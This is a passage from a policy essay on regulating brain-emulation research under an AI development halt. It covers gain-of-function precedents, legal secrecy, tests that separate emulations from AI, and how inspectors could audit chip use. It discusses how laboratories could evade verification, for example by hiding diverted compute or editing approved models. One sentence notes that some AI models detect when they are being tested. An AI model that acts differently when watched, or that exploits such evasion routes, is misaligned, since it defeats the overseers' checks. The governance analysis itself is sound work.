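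In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which could only advise, asked both groups to publish their conclusions but withhold the details that would let others repeat the work. Flu researchers then agreed to stop such experiments, and according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, they did not resume them until January 2013.

The board reversed its advice after about three months. Laboratories that tracked bird flu needed to know which mutations to look for, and nobody had a workable way to send the details only to them. Fouchier had also described his work at a conference before the board saw it. When the board met again in March 2012, it had revised manuscripts and new information about how the mutations could help surveillance. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. *Nature* printed Kawaoka's in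 May, and *Science* printed Fouchier's in June. The Dutch government had treated sending Fouchier's manuscript abroad as an export of sensitive technology, so he had to obtain a licence before sending it.

On the day the board's March meeting began, the US government announced that agencies would review work on dangerous pathogens before a manuscript was written. Akst reports in *Risky Research Review* that the policy covered all federally funded studies of 15 pathogens and toxins, including those already under way. The change was sensible because by the time the board had read the two papers, the viruses existed and many people knew how to make them.

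### From a funding pause to a ban

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It also asked researchers who already had grants for such experiments to stop them voluntarily. Scientists could still study natural strains, unless they expected their tests to make a virus more dangerous.

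The pause affected 21 projects. The head of the funding agency could exempt work urgently necessary for public health or national security, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted ten of the projects, five on influenza and five on MERS. The MERS projects had a strong case because researchers needed an infected animal in which to test drugs and vaccines, but the virus doesn't infect ordinary mice and the pause forbade adapting it to them.

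The government ended the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing risky projects one at a time. It approved new work by both bird flu groups in 2018, but the public found out only when a journalist reported it the following year. New rules in 2024 didn't fully solve this lack of disclosure. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the policy, gave the rules an A minus but was disappointed that the government wouldn't publish details of risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

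In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause on gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. *US-funded gain-of-function research paused for stiffer oversight* (Serebrov, 2025) calls the pause a throwback to the Obama administration. Some researchers welcomed the order but worried that its vague wording would stop fairly safe studies, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. They had reason to worry, since Huxiu reports that agencies suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. ASM, a society of microbiologists, complained that NIH had stopped experiments that tuberculosis researchers had done safely for more than 40 years, halting work on new drugs and diagnostics.

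The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) followed in July. It replaces the list of pathogens with seven forbidden outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or recreating an extinct one. Federal agencies can't fund an experiment that is meant to produce such an outcome, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if the result could seriously harm society. If the outcome is merely possible, a new independent body reviews the project first, normally within 90 days. Anyone who gets a forbidden result unexpectedly must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A laboratory that fails to recognise and report such a result can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

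The policy has large gaps. It doesn't cover privately funded work, though universities that take federal money have to report such work every year. It also permits purely computational research, even research that designs new pathogens, because the physical danger starts when someone makes one. A halt couldn't copy that exemption, since a dangerous AI is itself a computer program.

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the date the policy would take effect. The 2025 suspensions remain until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review body, which only makes a recommendation before the funding agency decides. Martonicz (2026) reports in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* that infectious disease experts warn that limiting carefully regulated research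 could weaken preparations for future outbreaks.

Nobody can yet predict how strict the policy will be. A footnote tells reviewers to weigh medical benefits against possible harm, so two panels could reach opposite conclusions about the same experiment. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch as saying the policy could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive".

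### Secrecy by law

The 2026 policy controls funding and only suggests that journals consider reviewing risky manuscripts more strictly. American law also has ways to make research secret. Scher and colleagues cite some of these as precedents for the research restrictions in their draft treaty.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" secret unless the government decided that publication was safe. Such information is called "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone.

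Whether such limits on publishing are constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked the article in March. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, so the government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on it, and the magazine published the article.

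Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a government agency that thinks an invention would endanger national security can have the patent office withhold the patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the idea. Several thousand of these secrecy orders are in force. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one for an encryption device. The government withdrew it within months, after public protests.

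Neither law suits a discovery about learning. Secrecy orders would not cover most neuroscientists, who publish without seeking a patent. A born-secret rule would cover them, but one that applied to "all data on how synapses change" would include ordinary textbooks and the work of thousands of laboratories. Most nuclear secrets, by contrast, started inside a single government programme. Secrecy was also not the only barrier to building a bomb, because a reader of Morland's article still needed plutonium or enriched uranium.

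Under a halt, limits on AI chips would help in a similar way, but a good enough learning rule could defeat them. Anyone could keep 16 H100s without declaring them, and those chips would need two years to reach the draft treaty's training limit. If a new rule cut the necessary computing tenfold, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about ten weeks. A hundredfold cut would reduce that to one week. Secrecy is most justified for discoveries of this size. For smaller ones, the treaty's technical agency could lower the training limits and allow the research to be published.

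### A learning rule found by accident

A team studying mice might discover the rule by which synapses adjust after only a few examples, without realising that it matters to AI. Fouchier knew that his virus could spread once ferrets in the next cage fell ill, but the mouse team would have to train an artificial network with the rule to learn whether it matters, and the halt might forbid that test. Even AI researchers can take decades to recognise how useful a method is. Backpropagation became widely known in 1986, but its advantage in recognising images was not clear until 2012. Most learning rules inspired by the brain have done worse than backpropagation on hard problems, so a panel that reviewed every paper on synaptic plasticity would raise many false alarms and could still miss an important discovery.

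Review would work better at the step from biology to AI. Laboratories could freely measure plasticity and use the results in brain models, but they would need permission to test a new learning rule on tasks unrelated to the brain. They would declare in advance whether they planned such tests. The US policy lets its review body audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless, and an emulation regulator could do the same if its panel included AI researchers. The regulator shouldn't punish a biologist for failing to foresee a use in AI, but it could punish one for concealing a successful test.

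Article IX of the draft treaty requires each government to set up "secure infrastructure for reporting and containment of inadvertent discoveries" that count as restricted research. National agencies then share the reports with the international division that decides whether the research is Controlled or Banned. Every member country has a representative in that division, so a full report on a newly discovered learning rule could reveal it to dozens of governments. It would be safer to report only the size of the improvement at first and show the rule itself to a small panel.

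The article sets no deadline for reporting or for a decision. It also doesn't protect researchers who report promptly, and the agency that receives their reports can impose penalties, so a frightened researcher might say nothing. A halt should give immunity to anyone who stops and reports within a day, and let the team publish after 90 days unless the panel has decided otherwise.

By then the discovery may have spread. Scher and colleagues suggest adapting US procedures for classified information that ends up on the wrong computers. These procedures could work inside a few institutions, but not once strangers have downloaded a paper. If the underlying recordings are public, another team could also find the rule independently. As a condition of their licence, laboratories working on plasticity would therefore have to agree to an internal check before they posted results or presented them at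 a conference.

Secrecy can also reveal that there is something to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and urged Stalin to build a bomb. If papers on plasticity disappeared, or the treaty's agency suddenly cut its training limits a hundredfold, AI developers would draw a similar conclusion.

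Keeping discoveries about plasticity secret would set medicine back considerably, because plasticity is involved in epilepsy, addiction, memory loss and recovery from strokes. The tuberculosis suspensions show how easily a broad rule can stop useful work that poses little danger. Secrecy would also make emulations harder to trust. If only one laboratory knew the rule by which an emulated person learned, nobody else could check whether that person learned and changed as humans do.

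One compromise would be to publish the biology, including which synapses change and when, but withhold the method of applying it to AI. The bird flu board tried something similar and failed partly because it had no way to share the withheld details. A halt would need a list of hospitals and outside reviewers approved to receive such details before the first discovery of this kind. A skilled AI developer might still work out the method from the published biology. The panel would have to withhold the biology as well if it expected that to happen and the learning rule was powerful enough to make 16 undeclared chips dangerous.

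## Legal tests for telling an emulation from an AI system

Special rules for emulation laboratories, whether on publishing, computing or licences, can only work if a regulator can tell which laboratories those are. Brain models and AI systems share most of their methods, so this is hard to do from the code alone. The existing models do make it possible to try out legal tests and see what mistakes each would cause. Written as conditions for accepting a model as an emulation, seven candidates are:

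- Origin: its neurons and connections come from measurements of one or more brains.
- Fitted share: it has no more fitted values than measured ones.
- Fidelity: it predicts recordings or experiments that its makers didn't use to fit it, and does so better than simple guessing.
- Wiring: it does clearly worse when random connections replace the real ones and its makers retrain everything else.
- Purpose: its design and size are reasonable for the biological aim that its makers state.
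- Ability: it stays below a fixed score on tests of general ability.
- Methods: its makers trained it only to match recordings from a brain, never to do a task.

| Model | Origin | Fitted share | Fidelity | Wiring | Purpose | Ability | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation network | No | No | No | No | Yes, as a tool | Yes | No |
| flyvis | Yes | Yes, without its decoder | Mostly | Yes, for recordings | Yes | Yes | No |
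| Fly network trained to add | Yes | No | Untested | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| Mouse activity model | No | No | Activity only | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Untrained fly model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digital sphinx | Worm part only | Probably not | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human emulation | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on the laboratory | No | Unknown |

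A good test would accept flyvis, the untrained fly model and an accurate human emulation. It would reject the other four because the segmentation network only makes maps, the mouse model predicts neural activity without reproducing how neurons affect one another, and the sphinx and the addition network owe their performance to training on tasks. A halt could still exempt useful tools that fail the test, and passing would not entitle everyone to run a human emulation.

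### Where each test fails

The origin test wrongly accepts the addition network, which has a real fly's connections and little else from the fly. If the law required measurements from one particular brain, the test would also wrongly reject the first human emulation, which will probably combine many people's data.

Comparing the number of fitted values with the number of measured ones correctly classifies all six existing models, if the regulator ignores flyvis's decoder and counts the network added to the sphinx. But this test is easy to cheat. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains 523 million detected synapses. A developer could attach a language model with half a billion weights to that map and still have more measured values than fitted ones. An honest laboratory might also fail the test. If it measured the size of every synapse and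 fitted one strength for each, the totals would be equal, and one more fitted value would break the rule.

The wiring test also accepts the addition network, and it can reject a model because the model is faithful. The fly network with bounded gains recognised shapes better with random wiring than with the real wiring. The comparison also has to change only the wiring, which is difficult. Dhawan compared flyvis with ordinary networks trained on the same task, but warns that they also differed in their memory of earlier frames, their time constants and their training schedule. An ordinary network with the same number of parameters had a slightly lower error than flyvis on the film clips used for the comparison (1,099 against 1,133), so doing the task well is no evidence that a network emulates a fly.

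The whaling court judged purpose by asking whether a program's design was reasonable for its stated aims. This test gives an odd result for the sphinx. The stated aim of *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues, 2026) was to show that a convincing walk proves little, and the design suits that aim perfectly, so the sphinx would pass. Broad aims cause more trouble. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* lists reverse-engineering "evolution’s solutions to hard computational problems" among the uses of brain models, and an AI company could adopt that aim word for word.

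A cap on ability does not test whether a model copies a brain, since all six existing models and every chess program would pass. It would also reject a working emulation of an ordinary human, because the emulation would have human abilities.

The methods test rejects flyvis, which learned to estimate motion, and accepts the mouse model. More worryingly, it might also accept a network trained to predict the brain activity of people in conversation, which could learn a good deal about language without being given a language task. A list of approved techniques, like the one in the draft treaty, would be weaker still, because it would include backpropagation, and every trained model in the table uses backpropagation or could be retrained with it.

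### Fidelity as a legal standard

Fidelity is the test closest to the meaning of "emulation," but a law would have to define how much is enough. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish between whether a model has the right parts and whether it makes the right predictions. They grade the parts on seven scales, which cover the five features in their minimum standard (neurons, wiring, cell types, the detail of each neuron and time resolution). The scales also cover plasticity and neuromodulation (chemical signals that adjust whole circuits). A model that meets the minimum standard is only a candidate, and its fidelity depends on how well its predictions match a real brain.

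A regulator could use the scales to decide which models may apply and the predictions to decide which ones pass. It shouldn't require a high score on every scale, because when Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, none scored highly on all of them.

There is also no agreed standard for how accurate an emulation's predictions must be. A 2008 roadmap from the Future of Humanity Institute had a section on success criteria, but Zanichelli and colleagues still found no standard criteria in 2025. Carboncopies, an organisation that works towards whole brain emulation, ties the criteria to what an emulation is for. This makes scientific sense, since a model for studying epilepsy needn't preserve anyone's memories, but in law it would let a laboratory choose an easier standard by stating a more modest purpose.

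Whatever the pass mark, it has to allow for lucky guessing. A regulator could do this with balanced accuracy, the measure that Li and colleagues used for proofreading models. In its largest test, the untrained fly model was right about ten of the 14 types of neuron that cause movement and 91 of the 92 that don't:

(10/14 + 91/92) ÷ 2 ≈ 85%

Always answering "no movement" would score 50%.

The experiments should include perturbations, in which researchers silence or stimulate chosen neurons. The mouse activity model would fail such a test. A regulator could choose the neurons after the laboratory had submitted its model, so that the laboratory could not fit the model to the test results.

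This test is the best of the seven, but it is weakest for human emulations, which matter most. It works for flies but not for people, because nobody may silence a volunteer's neurons one by one before scanning the brain. *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021) suggests a substitute, which is to damage part of the software and compare the result with the effects of brain injury or mental illness. For a human emulation that might be conscious, the law would then require an injury as a condition of a licence. Comparing the emulation's responses with those of volunteers who had taken ordinary medical drugs would be gentler but much less precise.

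### Combining the tests

Stricter versions of two tests would together classify the cases in the table correctly. The laboratory would have to trace every part of the running model to something measured in a brain, and the model would have to predict the effects of perturbations.

The requirement to trace every part excludes the segmentation network, the mouse model, the sphinx and a language model attached to a map of mouse cortex. The addition network can't pass the perturbation test unless its makers compare it with real flies, and it would probably fail even then, because training determined whether each connection excites or inhibits. The untrained fly model passes. Flyvis could also pass if the regulator treated its decoder as a measuring instrument, but each of its 50 trained versions would have to be tested separately, because they don't all depend on the fly's main motion detectors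 to the same degree.

A laboratory could still evade this combination by winning approval for a faithful model and then training it to do something else. Approval should therefore cover one fixed set of parameter values and lapse if engineers change them, but not if the model's own plasticity does. Editing is harder to detect. If engineers altered a few million of a human emulation's 170 trillion synapses to make it cleverer, it would still predict almost everything that the unedited version did. Only a duty to declare every change and the reason for it would reveal such edits.

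A model can also be a real emulation and part of an AI project. In *Innate Orientating Behavior of a Multi-Legged Robot Driven by the Neural Circuits*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated the worm's whole nervous system and used it to control a robot, aiming to improve "bionic intelligence". The programme behind *The whole brain architecture approach* is trying to build general AI by referring to the brain, and it scores its software on fidelity. As the programme gets closer to its goal, its software might do better on an emulation test.

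A faithful copy of a human brain would be generally intelligent, so no test of likeness can keep generally intelligent systems out of permitted research. The purpose and ability tests have to limit how much computing a project gets and how capable a system it may run.

### What EU law offers

The European Union's AI Act defines AI, and its research exclusions at first appear to cover emulation. According to the current text, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system is "a machine-based system that is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". It may adapt after deployment, has explicit or implicit objectives, and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect a physical or virtual environment. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending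 law of July 2026, left this definition and both research exclusions unchanged.

The word "infers" is the most important part of the definition for an emulation. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) apply it mainly to whether developers built a system using machine learning or encoded knowledge. On that reading, flyvis is probably an AI system because it learned from data. The case for treating the untrained fly model as ordinary software is stronger, since people wrote its equations and one constant sets the strength of every synapse. A laboratory couldn't avoid the definition just by switching off plasticity, because a system can count as AI without adapting after deployment.

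The guidelines also exclude some physics simulations that use machine learning to estimate values for established models, and give weather forecasting as the example. An emulation laboratory could argue that it does the same with the physics of neurons. The argument is weak for now, because the exclusion is for speeding up methods that already work, and no brain model has a track record like that of weather models.

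A strict reading of the definition might exclude a human emulation built entirely from measurements, because its makers would have used no machine learning to set its values. A cruder emulation with many fitted values would be covered. A court would probably avoid this odd result by pointing out that the emulated person learns and makes decisions. The draft treaty avoids it by defining AI by the tasks a system performs.

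One of the Act's two research exclusions covers systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Most of today's brain models would qualify. The word "sole" makes this test stricter than the one in the whaling case, where the court allowed Japan to sell the meat as long as the science justified the catch. A company that planned to hire out emulated workers could not rely on this exclusion, however good its neuroscience. But AI research is also scientific research, so a model built only to invent better AI might qualify.

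The other exclusion covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, apart from tests in real-world conditions. The exclusions suit the Act because it mostly regulates products and, according to the guidelines, the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under it anyway. A halt has to control the research itself, so the research exclusion would be disastrous there. A company could train a superintelligence and stay within the exclusion until it put the system to use.

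Neither exclusion sets its own scientific standard, though the preamble, as the AI Act Explorer reproduces it, says research should follow "recognised ethical and professional standards". When the European Commission proposed the 2026 amendments, it acknowledged the need for guidance on applying both exclusions and promised to prioritise it.

The Act judges a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's promotional material and technical documents. A halt on AI development could usefully adopt the same approach and apply it to investor pitches. If a laboratory told the regulator it was studying memory but told investors it would make AI training cheaper, the pitch would be evidence against it.

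### A definition, a list or a licence

These tests could go into a statutory definition, a regulator's list, or licence conditions, and the choice would largely determine who has to prove what.

Under a **statutory definition**, a laboratory can read the law, decide that its model is an emulation and start work. If the authorities disagree, they have to prove that it is not one, usually beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal case. This protects researchers from arbitrary officials, but the laboratory has most of the evidence the authorities need. Definitions also become outdated, as British courts found when cloning produced embryos without fertilisation. And a definition written for one law may not suit another. Scher and colleagues adapted their definition of AI from a US senator's AI Whistleblower Protection Act. A broad definition lets a whistleblower law protect more people, but it makes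 a ban prohibit more research.

A **list** is quicker to update and easier to obey. A regulator could list particular releases, though not every kind of emulation, for the same reason that the Commission's guidelines rule out an exhaustive list of AI systems. For example, Dhawan used version 1.2.0 of the flyvis software with its 50 published sets of values, and anyone could check that their copy matched. The regulator would examine the model once, and later users would only have to show that they hadn't changed it. New models would have to wait to be listed, so a list can't be the only way to get permission.

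Under a licensing system, a laboratory must show that its work is permitted before starting. The draft treaty already leans towards this approach. Its technical agency can refuse a large training run solely because it didn't get enough access to the data, and the treaty presumes that unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. That presumption is reasonable for someone who hides a data centre but harsh on a neuroscientist who has miscounted FLOP. A fairer version would let the laboratory rebut the presumption with records made before the dispute.

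Even careful scientists may lack records of what a model was trained on. Dhawan couldn't establish which film clips had been used to train the released flyvis models, and the most likely reconstruction included 11 of the 16 clips in the comparison. This doesn't undermine flyvis's match with neural recordings, because its makers never trained it on those recordings. But a laboratory that had to prove its model's fidelity on new data would fail if it couldn't show which data the model had been trained on. Dhawan also wrote down predictions before running the analyses but had no outside timestamp to prove it. Licence applicants could file their predictions and lists of training data with the regulator in advance, at almost no cost.

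How much proof to demand should depend on the cost of a mistake. Let p be the chance that a project is really AI development in disguise, H the harm of wrongly permitting it, and R the harm of wrongly refusing it. Refusal is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × R, or p > R ÷ (R + H)

Suppose that wrongly refusing a fly model does four times as much harm as wrongly permitting it. The regulator should then refuse only if it sees a more than 80% chance that the project is disguised AI development. If wrongly permitting a human-scale project would be 999 times worse than wrongly refusing it, the regulator should refuse if it sees a more than 0.1% chance. The ratios are invented, but the difference between the two cases is realistic.

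For small animal models, the authorities should have to prove that a project is AI development, and a definition with a list of approved releases is enough. For anything approaching a human brain, the laboratory should have to prove that its project is not AI development, because no regulator could reduce its doubt to one in a thousand without the laboratory's records. This would cost little compared with the tens of billions of dollars that a human emulation needs. The same requirement could close a university group working on mice, so the regulator should pay for the tests at that scale and let the group continue with smaller models while it waits.

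## How inspectors could check an emulation project

A laboratory that has to prove its project isn't AI development needs records that an inspector can test. Consider an invented example. A university consortium has sliced and imaged one mouse's brain. Before the mouse died, the consortium also recorded an hour of activity from nearly all of its neurons, which nobody can do yet. It now has 250 H100s for a year to build a working model with fixed synapses. The draft treaty makes it keep them in a declared facility, because there are more than 16. It files this plan:

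| Stage | Assumption | FLOP | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image processing | 100,000 operations per voxel | 2.5 × 10²² | 18,000 |
| Segmentation | Flood-filling with a tenfold saving | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,190,000 |
| Fitting | 1,000 passes through the recording | 8.6 × 10²² | 606,000 |
| Simulation | 1,000 hours of mouse time | 2.9 × 10²² | 202,000 |
| Evaluation | 2,000 one-minute experiments | 10²¹ | 7,000 |

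Proofreading would take people years but needs few chips, so the plan leaves it out. The chip-hours come from

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × efficiency × 3,600)

where 9.9 × 10¹⁴ is the number of operations an H100 can do in a second. The consortium assumes 40% efficiency for the first two stages. For the other three it assumes only 4%, because chips that simulate neurons spend most of their time fetching synapse data from memory. Only the fitting is a training run, and at 8.6 × 10²² FLOP it needs the inspectors' approval.

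### Counting chip-hours like plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have done this kind of accounting for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. As Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains, each facility sends it an itemised list of its material, with the type, quantity, form and location. The agency compares these lists with what its inspectors measure. At its simplest, the sum is

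unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

A gap between records and measurements needs an explanation if it is larger than the measurement error. For plutonium, the International Atomic Energy Agency's benchmark is 8 kilograms, enough that the agency can't rule out someone making a bomb with it.

Inspectors could treat chip-hours the same way. The consortium's chips can supply 250 × 8,760 = 2.19 million hours, and its plan accounts for 2.02 million. At 40% efficiency, the remaining 167,000 hours could supply 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. That is a quarter of the treaty's ceiling for training, but 24 times the level at which approval is required. Electricity meters could show whether the chips were idle during those hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this method compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator shows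 that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation.

The declared hours are a bigger problem than the gap. Fitting, simulation and evaluation use the chips so inefficiently that they take 815,000 chip-hours. AI training at 40% efficiency could do 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the same number of chip-hours, which is above the ceiling. So inspectors need to do more than confirm that the chips were busy when the consortium said they were. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI chips use anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of their capacity, and that there is no simple way to deduce the figure from outside measurements.

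Article VII of the draft treaty lets the Coalition Technical Body limit how fast chips do arithmetic. Capping arithmetic at 5% of the rated speed during these three stages would reduce the most computation anyone could hide in them to about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The cap wouldn't slow a genuine brain model, as long as engineers can limit arithmetic without also slowing memory.

A chip looks the same whatever it ran, so someone has to record what it runs at the time. This makes computation harder for inspectors to check than plutonium, which is still there a year later.

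Inspectors could count an emulation project's brain tissue and microscope time, which an AI company doesn't have, but they couldn't count its ideas. In Baker and colleagues' comparison of AI resources, chips are specialised and physically large, while data and algorithms have almost no physical footprint.

### From the images to the finished model

For image processing, the consortium declares the animal, the volume of tissue, the microscopes and the images, and an inspector checks that they are consistent. About 500 cubic millimetres of brain should give about 250 petabytes of images at one byte per voxel. Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years, so an archive of that size attributed to two microscopes over six months would be suspicious. If the consortium has kept some slices, the inspector can have one imaged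 again.

The computing cost of processing those images is much harder to judge. E11 Bio (2024), which is developing a rival mapping method, adapts Wellcome's figures and estimates that alignment and segmentation would cost $400 million a year for two years. At two dollars a chip-hour, the consortium's first two stages cost $2.4 million. Staff, storage and older software might explain much of the difference, but an inspector can't approve a budget when honest estimates are more than 300 times apart. Timing the software on one cubic millimetre first would be better, and should take 250 chips about ten hours.

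Segmentation is the easiest stage to check because the inspector can rerun any part of the brain separately. The consortium divides the brain into a million blocks, declares the network it used, and files a digital fingerprint of each block's result. Only then does the inspector choose blocks at random and run the network on them again. If the consortium had faked a fraction f of the blocks, the chance of missing this in n checks would be

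(1 − f)ⁿ

Diverting 10²⁴ FLOP to AI training would leave about 59% of the segmentation undone, and five checks would reveal that with 99% probability. Diverting 10²² FLOP would leave only 0.6% undone. The inspector would then need about 500 checks for a 95% chance of finding a fake, but these would take only 600 chip-hours. Reruns can't rule out that the consortium did all the work with less compute than it declared. The timing test provides some evidence about this, but it isn't conclusive.

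Before an emulation is fitted to recordings, inspectors can read all the training code and data, as for any run that needs approval. They should check that the program minimizes only the difference between simulated and recorded activity. Baker and colleagues suggest also requiring the code to have the plain structure of gradient descent, in which each update adds a simple function of the gradients to the parameters. This makes it hard to insert values computed elsewhere. Inspectors can trace the recordings back to the microscope's logs and the laboratory's animal records.

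Inspectors can also check the model's wiring against the brain images. A mouse brain would have about 260 billion synapses if all of it were as dense in them as the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex already mapped. If someone mixed in an AI model's billion weights, they would make up 0.4% of the connections. An inspector who checked 800 random connections against the images would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was missing from them. Inspectors can't check the fitted connection strengths this way, because there are no measurements to compare them with. They can only rerun parts of the fitting, starting from one saved copy of the model and checking that the program arrives at the next.

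Reruns don't always match, even when everyone is honest. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example where the same calculation produces 0 on one Nvidia chip and 0.0020 on another, because the chips round and add differently. Developers can avoid this if they plan for it. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reran 2,100 training steps of language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched exactly. For *OPEN-1B* (2026), a language model built so that outsiders can replay its whole training, computing a fingerprint at every step slowed training by 5% on one machine and 22% on six. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in training optimised for speed, and proposes accepting small differences instead.

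In a brain model, a rounding error can decide whether a neuron fires, and one extra spike can change what thousands of other neurons do next. Inspectors checking the simulation stage should therefore rerun very short stretches between saved states, or require exact replay. They can also compare fingerprints of the model's parameters before and after each run, which should match because the synapses are fixed.

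Power sensors could help inspectors tell what kind of work the chips are doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. From five-second recordings, they told training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. Training was easiest to recognise when the program updated the parameters. Fitting a brain model by backpropagation involves the same kind of update, so a sensor would probably label it as training, which is correct but doesn't show what the chips are training. The sensors would be more useful during simulation, when no training should happen. But at 97% accuracy, checking 250 chips every five seconds would produce about 5,400 wrong readings an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns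 over days.

In the evaluation stage, the inspector asks whether the result is a mouse brain. The State of Brain Emulation Report (2025) counts a model as "whole brain" if it covers at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume, which an inspector can check by counting. The better test uses data that the consortium has never seen, such as ten minutes of the recording and the results of some experiments that stimulated chosen neurons. Someone independent has to take custody of these data before the consortium starts fitting the model, and the stimulation experiments have to happen while the mouse is alive. Inspectors have little experience to base a pass mark on, because the 12 landmark simulations that *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* compares have had little validation against behaviour.

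Ability tests come last. Scher (2026) warns in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that test scores aren't definitive evidence of a violation, partly because some AI models detect when they are being tested. The expected result is at least clear for a mouse emulation, which fails if it can finish an English sentence. But an emulation that passes may still contain a learning rule that would be very valuable to an AI developer.

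### Auditors, interviews and informants

Inspectors can learn from chip records what a laboratory ran, but they have to ask its staff why. Article IX of the draft treaty provides for the United States and China to interview researchers who work close to restricted topics, and for tracking where those researchers work. It also proposes permanent auditors for borderline projects, an arrangement that would suit the consortium well. As a precedent, Scher points to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor who talks informally with the team every day has a fair chance of hearing that somebody tried a mouse learning rule on a language task, an experiment far too small to show up in the chip records.

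Article X protects whistleblowers and their families from retaliation, offers them asylum and cancels any contract that forbids them to speak. It doesn't pay them, although Scher and colleagues mention that governments could. An American programme for reporting securities fraud pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Whistleblowing works best in large organisations. Baker and colleagues count on the hundreds of people that a big AI project employs, any of whom might report it. But three people can test a learning rule, leaving few potential whistleblowers. In a field with fewer than 500 specialists, colleagues might also easily guess who had informed on them, so anonymous reporting would offer less protection than at a large company.

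If a country suspects a secret site, it can ask for a challenge inspection under the same article. The host must let inspectors in within 24 hours, and nobody can carry out more than 20 such inspections a year in one country. But the Executive Council has to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own soil. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the inspected country no right to refuse a challenge inspection, though no country has ever requested one.

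### What works now

On present evidence, methods that rely on people are closer to being usable than those that rely on chips, which still need research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Scher, who lists 28 ways to verify a research ban, thinks that whistleblower programmes, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from staff would be straightforward to set up, but that monitoring chip use first needs significant research. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around monitoring devices, whether built into chips or attached to them, until that research is done.

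*Verification for International AI Governance* is more optimistic about data centres, concluding that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI development there within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building special monitoring hardware and a data centre that all sides trust. Someone would still have to interpret the evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster, but leaves open which workloads the rules should allow.

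Because verification methods are immature, the consortium could have to switch off its chips even if it did nothing wrong. Article VII requires this when the available methods can't provide enough assurance about how the chips are used. A mouse project has few secrets, so unlike an AI company, it could publish its images, code and saved states and let any interested laboratory rerun them. A trusted data centre is necessary mainly when the owner wants to hide the work from the people checking it.

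### Projects that nobody declares

An attempt to emulate a whole mouse brain would be difficult to hide. It would need dozens of microscope-years, petabytes of storage, a cluster well above the treaty's limit and many of the few people who know how to do it. Suppliers and former colleagues would notice. The greater worry is that someone could secretly use the findings of emulation research.

Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind two leading AI models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, and knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Ordinary hardware is another gap, since a fly model runs on a laptop. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of enforcement methods, covers specialised AI chips but leaves consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors to later research. Monitoring a building also can't stop a researcher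 who has understood how mouse synapses learn from leaving with that knowledge.

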